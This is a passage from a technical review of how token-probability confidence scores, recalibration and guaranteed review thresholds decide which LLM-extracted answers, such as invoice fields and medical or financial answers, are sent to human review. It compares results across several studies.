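Wordy answers are a likely cause. In the AUROC figures for these two sets, an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is at least 0.5. Suppose the reference answer to a contract question is "30 days" and a model answers "The payment is due within 30 days". Its F1 is 2 × 2 / (7 + 2) = 0.44, so this correct answer counts as wrong.

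The two rules treat that answer very differently. Suppose each word is one token, and "The" has a probability of 0.70, "30" has 0.85 and the other five have 0.99 each. Another model output is just "30 days", with token probabilities of 0.85 and 0.97.

| Answer | Scorer's verdict | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | correct | 0.908 | 0.85 |
| The payment is due within 30 days | wrong | 0.922 | 0.70 |

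The minimum gives the wordy answer the lower score, and the evaluation counts this as detecting an error, even though the score is low only because of uncertainty about how to begin the sentence. The geometric mean gives it the higher score because easy tokens raise the average, and the evaluation counts this as a mistake. Santilli and colleagues described the same kind of bias, in which answer length affects both the confidence score and the verdict.

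Qiao and colleagues also used a stricter scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if its similarity in meaning to the reference scored at least 0.9. A full sentence would seldom score that high against a two-word reference. Under this rule, the geometric mean's AUROC for Llama-2-7B on CoQA fell further, to 0.323. Across the first four sets, the minimum's average lead over the geometric mean grew from 10.9 points to 13.1.

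This can't be the whole explanation. The minimum also scored highest on SQuAD and CoQA for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where the geometric mean had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66 and so did not rank the answers backwards. Human labels for the short answers would show how much of the minimum's lead is real. The study used human labels only for RAGTruth and FELM, where the responses were also longer, so its results can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of length.

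### Rules that use words and windows

The lowest word pair had the highest AUROC in 16 of the 19 comparisons on the question sets, and the minimum had the highest in the other three. The lowest word pair also did best on the longer responses.

Qiao and colleagues varied parts of the rule separately. Replacing pairs of words with pairs of tokens lowered the average AUROC on the first four question sets from 0.787 to 0.772. Averaging the pairs with a geometric or harmonic mean instead of an arithmetic one changed question-answering results by at most 0.34 percentage points, but on RAGTruth it lowered AUROC from 0.587 to below 0.39. A long response has so many pairs that it almost certainly contains an unlikely word, and with a geometric mean that one word determines the score for the whole response.

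Qiao and colleagues also tested MARS, which uses learned weights to reflect each token's importance to the meaning. Based on the published averages, its AUROC on the first four sets was about 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the geometric mean and 0.75 for the minimum. Weighting tokens by importance therefore improved on the geometric mean much less than taking the lowest token score did. They used the importance model released with MARS, and retraining it on the kind of answers being scored might have improved the result.

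DeepConf also looks for the least confident part of an output, but it changes the token score as well as the aggregation rule. According to the documentation of scorio, its score for one token is the negative average of the log-probabilities of the k most likely candidates:

token score = −(1/k) × (ln P₁ + … + ln P_k)

DeepConf's token score is high when the alternatives are very unlikely. It is 3.08 for three candidates with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 2.00 for candidates at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. These scores aren't probabilities, so a meaningful ECE would require recalibrating them first. If DeepConf's lowest-window score beat the average probability of an answer, it would be unclear whether the improvement came from the window or the new token score.

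Ma and colleagues describe such window methods mainly as a way to make reasoning more efficient, and suggest extending them to estimating correctness. A window that is useful in a page of reasoning may be longer than the whole answer when the answer is an invoice field.

### Fields read from images and invoices

Dmitriev and Liba (2026), in *Native Association*, tested three of the rules on very short fields. They trained a model with 0.77 billion parameters to find the players in a sports picture and read the number on each shirt. Because the model's output has to follow a fixed format, they ran the finished output through the model again without that restriction, so that the token probabilities reflected the full vocabulary.

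They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence score and compared it with the arithmetic mean and the minimum. They call the choice "immaterial" for these fields, and the main paper gives no figures for the comparison. Keeping only the half of the shirt numbers with the highest scores raised precision from 0.71 to 0.96, so the rules didn't perform alike merely because the token probabilities were uninformative.

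The rules tied because a shirt number has only one or two tokens. All the rules agree when there is one token. When there are two and one has a probability of 1, every rule ranks such numbers by the other token. The rules can disagree when they compare numbers of different lengths. For example, the minimum ranks a single token at 0.70 above a pair at 1 and 0.60, but either mean ranks it below the pair. Many invoice fields are longer, so the result applies best to quantities, page numbers and yes-or-no answers.

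Invoices provide only indirect evidence. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) had GPT-4o extract fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices with 55 kinds of field. GPT-4o got about 27% of the fields wrong. The average log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, had an AUROC of 0.705 and an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 0.145.

Kumar also trained a classifier on several statistics of the token probabilities, including the average, minimum, tenth percentile and spread. It reached an AUROC of 0.880 and lowered the AURC to 0.076. This suggests that the average alone discards useful information, but it doesn't show that the minimum recovers it, because Kumar didn't test the minimum or the tenth percentile alone. The classifier also used statistics from two extraction calls with different prompts and measures of how widely the model spread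 its probability over alternative tokens, and Kumar trained it on about a thousand labelled fields.

The test set also had only 267 fields, of which about 71 were wrong, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.035. The classifier's lead is far too large to be noise, but the test set might be too small to detect a difference of two or three points between the minimum and the average.

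### Which rule won where

The next table adds the comparisons from earlier sections. It includes only rules that the researchers applied to the same outputs.

| Study | Output | Rules compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | worked mathematics solutions | both means | ECE | geometric in 11 of 15, arithmetic in 4 |
| Ma and colleagues | final number after reasoning | both means | ECE | almost tied |
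| *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* | answers and worked solutions | both means, minimum | ECE | geometric for three models, minimum for one |
| *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* | descriptions of code | both means | calibration | geometric |
| *Calibrated Interpretation* | computer programs | mean, minimum | ECE | minimum, usually |
| Qiao and colleagues | answers to five question sets | geometric, minimum, word pair | AUROC | word pair in 16 of 19, minimum in 3 |
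| Qiao and colleagues | longer responses | geometric, minimum, word pair | AUROC | word pair, then geometric |
| Dmitriev and Liba | shirt numbers | both means, minimum | no figures given | tied |
| Borchmann and colleagues | document answers and fields | geometric, minimum | not specified | minimum |

Answer length explains part of the pattern. The rules tie when an answer has only one or two tokens. The minimum did well on answers to factual questions and poorly on long responses, except for computer programs, where it usually performed best even though programs can be long.

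The exception could arise because one wrong token can make a whole program fail, while a summary with an unusual word can still be correct. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because most of the studies don't record which tokens made an answer wrong. RAGTruth does, because people marked the false passages in its responses. The lowest word pair was the best of the compared methods at locating those passages, but its average precision was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect. At least in long responses, the least likely words are often not the wrong ones.

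The choice of metric explains more of the conflict. Most of the comparisons outside Qiao and colleagues' study used ECE, so a shift in the overall level of confidence could account for many of those results, including the minimum's success with programs. Such results depend on the model's accuracy on a given set of questions, so the ranking of two rules could reverse on another set even if neither rule got better at finding errors.

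The product of token probabilities is missing from the table because none of these studies compared it with another rule. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that it ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.841 on TriviaQA and 0.838 on GSM8K, but they tested no other way of combining the same probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.673 on BoolQ, where answers are a single "yes" or "no" token and the choice of rule could have made little or no difference. The lack of a comparison is a large gap for document question answering because DUDE's generative baselines used the product.

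A search in October 2026 found no public study that compares all four rules on document questions, though one may exist. The nearest result is from Borchmann and colleagues, who preferred the minimum for Arctic-TILT but give no figures. The comparison would take little extra computation, because all four scores come from the same stored token probabilities. Most of the effort would go into labelling enough wrong answers, especially among lists and long names, where the rules disagree most.

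## Correcting scores and setting a review threshold

Most of the token scores in these experiments were overconfident. An engineer with some labelled answers can recalibrate them, usually with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Recalibration changes the score values but usually not which answers score highest, so a firm still has to choose a review threshold and find out how many errors get past it.

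### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature τ, before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(its logit / τ) ÷ sum of e^(logit / τ) over the whole vocabulary

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which reduces overconfidence. The engineer takes labelled answers that the model hasn't trained on and searches for the temperature τ that gives the lowest average negative log-probability. Lamb and colleagues average over the tokens of the reference answers, so they don't need verdicts on the model's own output. Ma and colleagues fitted temperatures between 1.67 and 4.48 for their five models, and for each model the fitted temperature was highest on the hardest questions.

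Dividing by τ keeps the tokens at any one step in the same order, but it can change the order of whole answers because the aggregation rule combines the changed probabilities afterwards. In the next table, each token has only one alternative, and the score is the product of the token probabilities.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Product at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.704 |
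| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.538 |

B starts slightly ahead and ends far behind because the temperature lowers the score of each of its three tokens. Even one-token answers can change order, as in the earlier example of two questions with three candidates each.

Fitting the temperature can improve how answers are ranked by confidence. Lamb and colleagues measured doubt by how widely the sampled answers to a question spread over different meanings. They judged the model's most probable answer, which doesn't depend on the temperature. With a Qwen model on SQuAD, fitting the temperature raised AUROC from 0.590 to 0.707 when they measured the spread by counting the answers with each meaning. But they drew new samples at each temperature, so the gain doesn't come only from rescoring the same tokens.

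Systems for long documents often have two sets of scores to correct, because a retriever picks passages and a reader then looks for the answer in them. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, fitted one temperature for each part. For a system that copied answers from ten retrieved passages, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 37.1 points to 8.56 when they corrected only the reader, and to 2.94 when they fitted both temperatures together. The reader had trained on passages that contained the answer, so it was overconfident on passages that didn't, and the retriever's score helped to identify those cases.

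The ranking also improved here, with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), multiplied by 100, falling from 47.39 to 43.68. The best possible value was 26.71. Using two temperatures changes how much the retriever counts relative to the reader, which reorders the answers. It could also change which answer the system returns, so some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy.

### Platt scaling

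Platt scaling works on the finished confidence score. It needs a verdict, right or wrong, on each labelled answer. The engineer converts each score s to its log-odds, x = ln(s / (1 − s)), and fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the score unchanged. A smaller a pulls the scores closer together, and b moves them all up or down. A temperature applied to a finished score is the special case with b = 0. It leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 and can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so, unlike Platt scaling, it can't correct a system that scores everything at 0.97 and is right 35% of the time.

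If a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AURC and AUROC don't change. Ma and colleagues applied it to p(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is true. For a DeepSeek-R1 model on SVAMP, they fitted a = 0.022 and b = 0.83. If x is the log-odds of p(True), raw scores of 0.01 and 0.99 become 0.67 and 0.72. The model got 72.8% of these questions right. ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.013, but only because nearly every answer now had a score close to the overall accuracy.

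When the fit is based on few errors, the slope can even be negative. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got about 94% of the SVAMP questions right, so a set of 700 labelled questions would contain only about 40 errors. The fit gave a = −0.30 and b = 6.02, which would reverse the ranking. ECE still improved from 0.058 to 0.032, so an engineer who looked only at ECE would have missed the reversal.

### Isotonic regression

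Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected score. It starts with the labelled answers in order of raw score, lowest first, each given a value of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, it merges the two into a group and replaces both values with their average. It repeats this until the values never fall.

The ten answers in the worked example of calibration error, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The correct answer at 0.50 comes before the wrong one at 0.60, so they merge. The wrong answer at 0.90 merges with the three correct ones before it.

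| Raw scores | Correct answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.92, 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The result is a step function. It can't reverse the order of two answers, but it gives all answers on the same step the same score, so it changes the ranking only by adding ties. On these ten answers, AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.88 because merging turned misordered pairs into ties. That gain comes from fitting and testing on the same answers. On new answers, the ties discard any information the raw scores had within a step.

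The ECE of the corrected scores is zero on these ten answers, for the same reason, but it would not stay zero on new answers. The top step assigns a score of 1, which means certainty, based on two correct answers. The main danger of isotonic regression on small samples is that it can fit chance patterns that a map with one or two parameters is not flexible enough to fit.

### Results on the same kind of question

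Ma and colleagues fitted these methods on 700 to 7,473 labelled mathematics problems and tested them on separate ones. The table shows the ECE of the arithmetic mean of the final number's token scores.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
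| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |

Isotonic regression gave the lower ECE for all 15 pairs of model and question set with this score. Correction reduced ECE most where the uncorrected error was largest. Where the scores were already well calibrated, correction sometimes made them worse. For example, the ECE of p(True) for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K rose from 0.055 to 0.076 after isotonic regression.

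For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement on all three sets, although the two easier sets needed more for a stable improvement. Ma and colleagues explain this by the number of errors in the sample. Given its accuracy, the model would get about 32 of 50 random questions wrong on GSMHard but only about 9 on GSM8K.

An invoice system that is right 95% of the time would make two or three errors in 50 labelled answers. There is an 8% chance of it making none, in which case isotonic regression would raise every score to 1. Ma and colleagues suggest picking more of the wrong answers for the labelled set. The engineer would have to give those answers less weight in the fit, or the corrected scores would reflect the sample's inflated error rate.

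### A new supplier, form or model

A correction fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic maps on one combination of model and question set and applied them unchanged to others. The next table compares the resulting ECE on the new questions with the ECE of a map fitted on matching data. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen is Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Map fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | With this map | With its own map |
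|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 |

A map fitted on the easy questions improved calibration on the hard ones, but a map fitted on the hard questions made calibration worse on the easy ones, raising Llama's ECE by 0.189. The raw scores explain the pattern. If Llama was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on GSMHard, although its accuracy was 82.4% and 35.0%. These scores are too similar for a map to distinguish the two sets. The map from the easy set lowers them a little, which helps on the hard set but still leaves an ECE of 0.413. The map from the hard set lowers them far too much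 for the easy one.

The Platt parameters for Llama's p(True) also differ between datasets. If x is again the log-odds, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.95 with the parameters fitted on GSM8K and 0.71 with those fitted on GSMHard.

Applying one model's correction to another was even riskier. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's temperature of 3.90 to Llama's answers on GSM8K, instead of Llama's own 1.82, ECE rose to 0.824, equal to Llama's accuracy. The higher temperature must have pushed nearly all of Llama's scores down to about zero. A firm that upgrades its model should expect to fit the correction again, even if its documents stay the same.

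No one has published this test for invoices, but the mechanism doesn't depend on mathematics. Suppose a firm fits its correction on suppliers whose totals the system reads with 95% accuracy, then adds a supplier with faint scans, where accuracy is 70%. If the raw scores are barely lower for the faint scans, the new supplier's answers will get corrected scores near 0.95 and pass without review. A correction fitted on the faint scans would instead send many correct totals from the other suppliers to a person. Paying wrong amounts is worse than wasting time on unnecessary reviews, so it is safer to check everything from a new supplier or form type until the firm has enough labelled answers from it to test the old correction.

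Separate maps for each supplier would also change the ranking in a shared queue. Each map keeps the order of answers from its own supplier, but an answer from the faint scans might drop from 0.95 to 0.70 while one from a clear invoice rises from 0.90 to 0.96. In this way, labels can improve the ranking without any change to the token scores.

### The share of errors that review catches

If e is the overall error rate, the share of all errors that ends up in review is:

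share caught = (e − coverage × selective risk) ÷ e

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers (10%) are wrong. The firm accepts 800 answers (80%) without review, and 32 of those (4%) are wrong. The other 68 errors are among the 200 answers that a person checks, so review catches 68% of the errors. Checking 200 answers at random would catch 20% on average.

Selective risk alone can be misleading about the share of errors that review catches. If only 5% of all answers were wrong, the same coverage and selective risk would mean that review caught 36% of the errors. At an overall error rate of 4%, it would catch 20%, no more than checking the same number of answers at random. The formula also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error. A reviewer who overlooks one in ten would reduce the share of errors corrected from 68% to 61%.

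### The cost of a check and of a missed error

Whether this threshold is worth using depends on what checks and errors cost. The table continues the example of 1,000 answers, with an assumed cost of $1 per check.

| Cost of a missed error | Check nothing | Check 200 | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 | $264 | $1,000 |
| $10 | $1,000 | $520 | $1,000 |
| $50 | $5,000 | $1,800 | $1,000 |

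Using the threshold is the cheapest of these options when a missed error costs between about $3 and $25. The firm would do better to check nothing if a missed error costs less than that, and to check everything if it costs more. A better-placed threshold could widen the range.

If the scores are well calibrated, the costs give the best threshold directly. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, skipping the check costs (1 − p) × the cost of a missed error on average. The firm should accept the answer when that is less than the cost of a check:

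p > 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a check costs $1 and an error costs $10, the threshold is 0.90, and it rises to 0.98 if an error costs $50. This rule uses the scores as probabilities, so they need to be calibrated. If the scores are overconfident, the firm will accept answers that a person should have checked.

Calibration matters more when some errors cost more than others. Misreading a digit in a $40 invoice may cost less than reviewing the answer, while the same mistake in a $40,000 invoice could justify reviewing an answer scored 0.99. A firm then needs a different review threshold for each amount, and it can't set those thresholds from the ranking of answers alone.

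Some firms instead limit the error rate, for example to 2% of accepted answers. The two approaches aren't equivalent, because the limit applies to the average over all accepted answers. A threshold that meets it can still admit answers near the cut-off whose chance of being wrong is well above 2%.

### Why a threshold can miss its target

If we choose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate on labelled answers is within a limit, the error rate on later answers often exceeds that limit. Suppose 100 labelled answers score above some threshold and the true error rate there is 5%. There is a 12% chance that at most two of them are wrong, in which case the threshold appears to meet a limit of 2%. Searching many thresholds for the highest coverage makes this kind of error more likely.

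In tests on medical images, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how often thresholds chosen from the observed error rate exceeded the error limit on new questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded a 20% limit in 409 of 778 cases and a 10% limit in 350 of 514. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, which needs no labels, exceeded the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers. In the worst of these, 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

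### Learn-then-Test and conformal risk control

Learn-then-Test, a procedure by Angelopoulos and colleagues, demands a safety margin large enough to cover both the small sample and the search. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied it in four steps:

1. List 100 candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, count the labelled answers that it accepts and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The procedure allows a 5% chance of failure in total, so each of the 100 bounds may fail with a probability of only 0.05%.
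4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, accept nothing.

The error rate among accepted answers will then stay within the limit on future questions with a probability of at least 95%. In the same tests, the error rate with these thresholds exceeded a 20% limit in 1 of 210 cases, at 20.3%, and never exceeded a 10% limit in 34 cases.

The margin reduces coverage. For one combination of model and confidence score, the threshold based on the observed error rate accepted 54.7% of answers, of which 21.8% were wrong. The threshold with the guarantee accepted 32.2% of answers.

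It also sets a minimum number of labels. The next table gives the number of accepted labelled answers needed to prove a limit if none of them is wrong. The last column uses the bound from the medical study.

| Limit on the error rate | One threshold, fixed in advance | Best of 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 39 |
| 10% | 29 | 82 |
| 5% | 59 | 168 |
| 1% | 299 | 856 |

These are best-case figures. If the true error rate among accepted answers is 0.5%, a sample of 856 will contain about four errors, and the firm will need far more labels to show that the rate is below 1%. Testing fewer thresholds reduces the number of labels needed, as the middle column shows.

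Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, gives a guarantee about an average. It applies to a loss that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold rises. Selective risk doesn't qualify, because it can go either way when the firm accepts fewer answers, as it did in the ten-answer example. The generalized risk, which is the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong, does qualify. The firm chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

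(wrong accepted answers + 1) ÷ (labelled answers + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 labelled answers and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 errors. The margin is one extra error, much smaller than in Learn-then-Test, but the guarantee is weaker. The risk stays within the limit when averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, though it may exceed the limit for the one labelled sample that a firm has.

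Both guarantees assume that future questions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if the labelled answers had been drawn at random from the whole stream. A new supplier, scanner or model version breaks this assumption. The guarantees also cover only errors as the labels define them, so if the labels come from a string comparison that accepts "$4,378.50" for "$4,318.50", the guaranteed error rate ignores such mistakes. Learn-then-Test further assumes that nobody used the labelled answers to choose the candidate thresholds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues took their candidates from the scores of those answers, but when they used separate questions instead, coverage at the largest label budgets fell by at most 1.3 points for their retrained scores.

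### What labels bought in the medical study

Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied how many answers a hospital could accept for a given number of labels. Five open models, with accuracies between 31% and 72%, answered questions from three sets of medical images, and a language model judged the answers. Some confidence scores came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. The researchers had trained the probes on everyday photographs.

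A hospital with labelled medical questions can set the threshold with all of them, or use half to retrain the probe on medical images and the other half to set the threshold. The table compares these options for one probe and two of the models on SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays. It shows the percentage of answers the hospital could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 20%, averaged over five random draws of the labels.

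| Labelled questions | Qwen3-VL-8B, threshold only | Qwen3-VL-8B, retrained | InternVL3.5-14B, threshold only | InternVL3.5-14B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 29.5 | 0 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 43.0 |
| 1,000 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 30.5 | 70.0 |

Retraining the probe on 100 labels brought no improvement. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original probe already ranked answers well enough that it was better to use the labels to set the threshold until there were about 1,000 of them. For InternVL3.5-14B, retraining was better from 250 labels onward. A firm can try both approaches on the same labels, but the guarantee would then have to account for choosing the better result.

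Correcting the scores raised coverage less than retraining did. For a single model, an increasing map can't raise the guaranteed coverage, because it doesn't change the ranking and it uses up labels that could have been used to set the threshold. Correction did help when all five models shared one threshold. With 1,000 labels on SLAKE, a separate Platt map for each model put the models on a common scale and raised coverage from 6.8% to 15.0%. Retraining the probe raised it to 37.6%.

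The retrained probe learned, in part, which questions are hard. A classifier given only the question's text and category, without the image or the answer, had an AUROC of 0.786 on SLAKE, better than the original probe's 0.695. Guaranteed coverage with this classifier was 13.3%. For invoices, the field name might carry similar information, and including it takes no extra work.

The number of labels is also only meaningful if the answers are independent. All five models answered the same questions, so their errors tended to coincide. Treating every answer as separate evidence gave the original probe an apparent guaranteed coverage of 26.9% on SLAKE, but the risk on new questions was 20.9%, above the limit. Counting each question once reduced the coverage to 6.0% and the risk to 9.1%. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image, and the image is the right unit to count when the hospital hasn't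 seen the images before. Counted that way, none of the original confidence scores allowed any guaranteed coverage, while the retrained probe still allowed 30.6%.

A thousand labelled fields might come from only 100 invoices and ten suppliers. They are good evidence about new invoices from those suppliers, but for a new supplier they amount to little more than ten observations. A firm that expects new suppliers would learn more by labelling a few fields from each of many suppliers.

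Stricter error limits were mostly unachievable. At 10%, the best result for a single model with these label budgets covered 26.9% of answers, and at 5%, none of 462 tests produced a guarantee. Much of this is due to the models' accuracy, since even the best answered only 72.3% of the SLAKE questions correctly. A more accurate invoice system starts with an error rate closer to its limit, but it may also need to prove a rate of 1%, which takes many more labels.

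Daily review doesn't supply these labels, because people check only the answers below the threshold and the guarantee is about those above it. To find out whether the accepted answers still meet the limit after the documents change, the firm also has to have a person check a random sample of them.

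## Whether token scores find the answers that need human review

A firm that uses token scores to choose which answers a person checks assumes that when the model is wrong, at least one token in the answer tends to have a low probability. If so, the lowest-scoring answers will contain most of the errors. Most of the experiments described so far tested this assumption on mathematics problems or clean text. Less evidence comes from business documents, and much of it concerns confidence signals other than token scores.

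### A test on invoice fields

Kumar's experiment with GPT-4o on DocILE invoices is the most direct test. It compares the average log-probability of a value's tokens with other signals on the same 267 test fields, 26.6% of which were wrong. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company, and uses the comparison to support his own system, ExtractConf.

ExtractConf has GPT-4o read each document twice. The first prompt lists each field by name, so the model tends to supply a value even if the page has none. The second has it list the values it can see. The system compares the two readings and their positions on the page, and adds signals from a separate OCR program and the sharpness of the image. A classifier combines 40 such signals into one score.

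| Score | AUROC | ECE | AURC | Errors in the lowest-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.145 | 37% |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.146 | 36% |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.138 | 41% |
| Classifier, token statistics | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.076 | 57% |
| Classifier, OCR signals | 0.896 | 0.197 | 0.079 | 59% |
| Classifier, all signals | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.043 | 63% |

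The last column estimates the share of all errors that a firm would catch by checking the 20% of fields with the lowest scores. The estimate is calculated from the AUROC, assuming that the scores of right and wrong fields form bell curves of equal width. Checking 20% of fields at random would catch 20% of the errors. Even a perfect ranking would catch only 75%, because more than 20% of the fields are wrong.

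By this estimate, using the average token score to choose fields for review would catch nearly twice as many errors as random checks, but would still miss almost two thirds of all errors. The error rate among the accepted fields would fall from 26.6% to about 21%. With the classifier on token statistics, it would fall to about 14%, although that classifier also used each field's type (date, number or text).

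The raw scores were also far too high. The average log-probability had an ECE of 0.245 with 73.4% of fields correct, so if it was overconfident throughout, the average score was about 0.98. Every field scored above 0.5, so a firm that reviewed only fields scoring below 0.5 would have checked nothing. The full classifier was also badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.199, until Kumar recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which cut the ECE to 0.034 and barely changed the AUROC.

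Two of the results for the full system, though not its AUROC of 0.928, can't be right under the standard definitions. A perfect ranking of these fields would have an AURC of about 0.039, and a ranking with that AUROC can't have one below about 0.055, so the reported 0.043 is too low. Kumar also reports near-perfect accuracy when the system accepts 80% of the fields, but about 8% of the accepted fields would be wrong even if every rejected field were wrong.

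### Whether the document or the model causes the errors

Kumar argues that the document causes most extraction errors. When a model confidently misreads a smudged digit, the token score can't reveal the mistake, but OCR confidence measures how legible the digit was. He concludes that document quality predicts errors better than the model's uncertainty.

His results support a weaker conclusion. The classifier using OCR signals had an AUROC 0.016 higher than the one using token statistics, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. The token classifier had the slightly better AURC. A classifier built mainly on token probabilities would be unlikely to reach an AUROC of 0.880 if those probabilities had little to do with the cause of the errors.

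The OCR signals also measure more than legibility. Some record whether the extracted value appears in the OCR text and how closely the text at that spot resembles it. According to Kumar's definitions, the two most influential signals in the full system are of this kind. A poor match could mean that the page is hard to read or that the model invented a value on a clear page. Kumar doesn't sort the errors by cause, which leaves both explanations possible.

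The results suggest that a separate reading of the page adds information. Many firms already run OCR, so they could compare its text with the model's answer without calling the model again. This check fails when the model gets its text from the same OCR program, because the same misread digit then appears in both.

### Accepting fields without review

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, studied straight-through processing, in which software approves extracted values without human review. They work for OCBC, a bank in Singapore, but tested on public data consisting of real invoices (DocILE), synthetic invoices (FATURA) and advertising order forms (VRDU). Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, extracted the fields.

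The paper describes token log-probabilities as weakly related to whether a field is correct, but it didn't test them. Its baselines were the model's stated confidence and the model's agreement across five answers. The results therefore can't show how well a token score would have done on the same fields.

The paper's system adds three groups of signals. The first measures how legible the value is and how well it matches the OCR text. The second compares the value's position relative to the nearest label with the field's usual position on similar past pages. The third checks rules, such as whether the net amount and the tax add up to the total, and whether the second model gives the same value. A classifier combines the signals, and Learn-then-Test sets the threshold.

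The table shows the percentage of fields that the software could approve at three limits on the error rate among approved fields. For stated confidence, it shows the better of the two models' results at each limit. The combined system uses both models and, when they disagree, keeps the value with the higher score.

| Documents | Score | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | stated confidence | 0.3 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
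| DocILE | combined system | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| FATURA | stated confidence | 1.4 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| FATURA | combined system | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| VRDU | stated confidence | 1.5 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| VRDU | combined system | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

On DocILE, Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.736, higher than that of the token average in Kumar's test, but it allowed almost no automation at a 10% error limit. Qwen got 48.3% of those fields wrong, so meeting the limit requires a score that can separate out a group with about a fifth of that error rate. A few confident errors at the top of the ranking are enough to prevent this. The token average might have the same problem on these fields, but its AUROC alone isn't enough to tell.

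Even the combined system leaves many errors per invoice. The DocILE documents had about ten labelled fields each. At a 10% error limit, the software would approve about five of them, including an average of up to one wrong field for every two invoices. The 49.4% coverage figure also measures fields rather than invoices. An invoice needs no human attention only if the software approves every field that the payment depends on, so the share of such invoices could be much lower.

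The rules for marking a field correct also affect these figures. Amounts must match to within half a cent, but two dates match if they share two components, such as the month and the year. A due date of 6 July 2020 would count as correct when the invoice says 21 July 2020. The error limit doesn't cover such mistakes, although they could lead to a late payment. Correct names, on the other hand, can be marked wrong. "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" counts as wrong because the reference answer leaves out the radio station's call sign.

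### A free score on financial charts

The probability a model gave its own answer did well on one set of financial questions. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared this token score, which takes no extra computation, with seven other confidence scores on five open models. Three of the seven were prompt-based, including p(True), and four were probes that read the model's internal states.

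The next table shows the percentage of questions that the models could answer with an error rate of at most 20%. Most of the figures for the answer's probability are calculated by subtracting the gains the paper reports over it.

| Questions | Accuracy | Answer's own probability | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinChart-Bench (charts) | 60.8% | 39.2% | 38.7%, p(True) |
| MME-Finance, English (documents) | 44.8% | 3.9% | 21.1%, p(True) |
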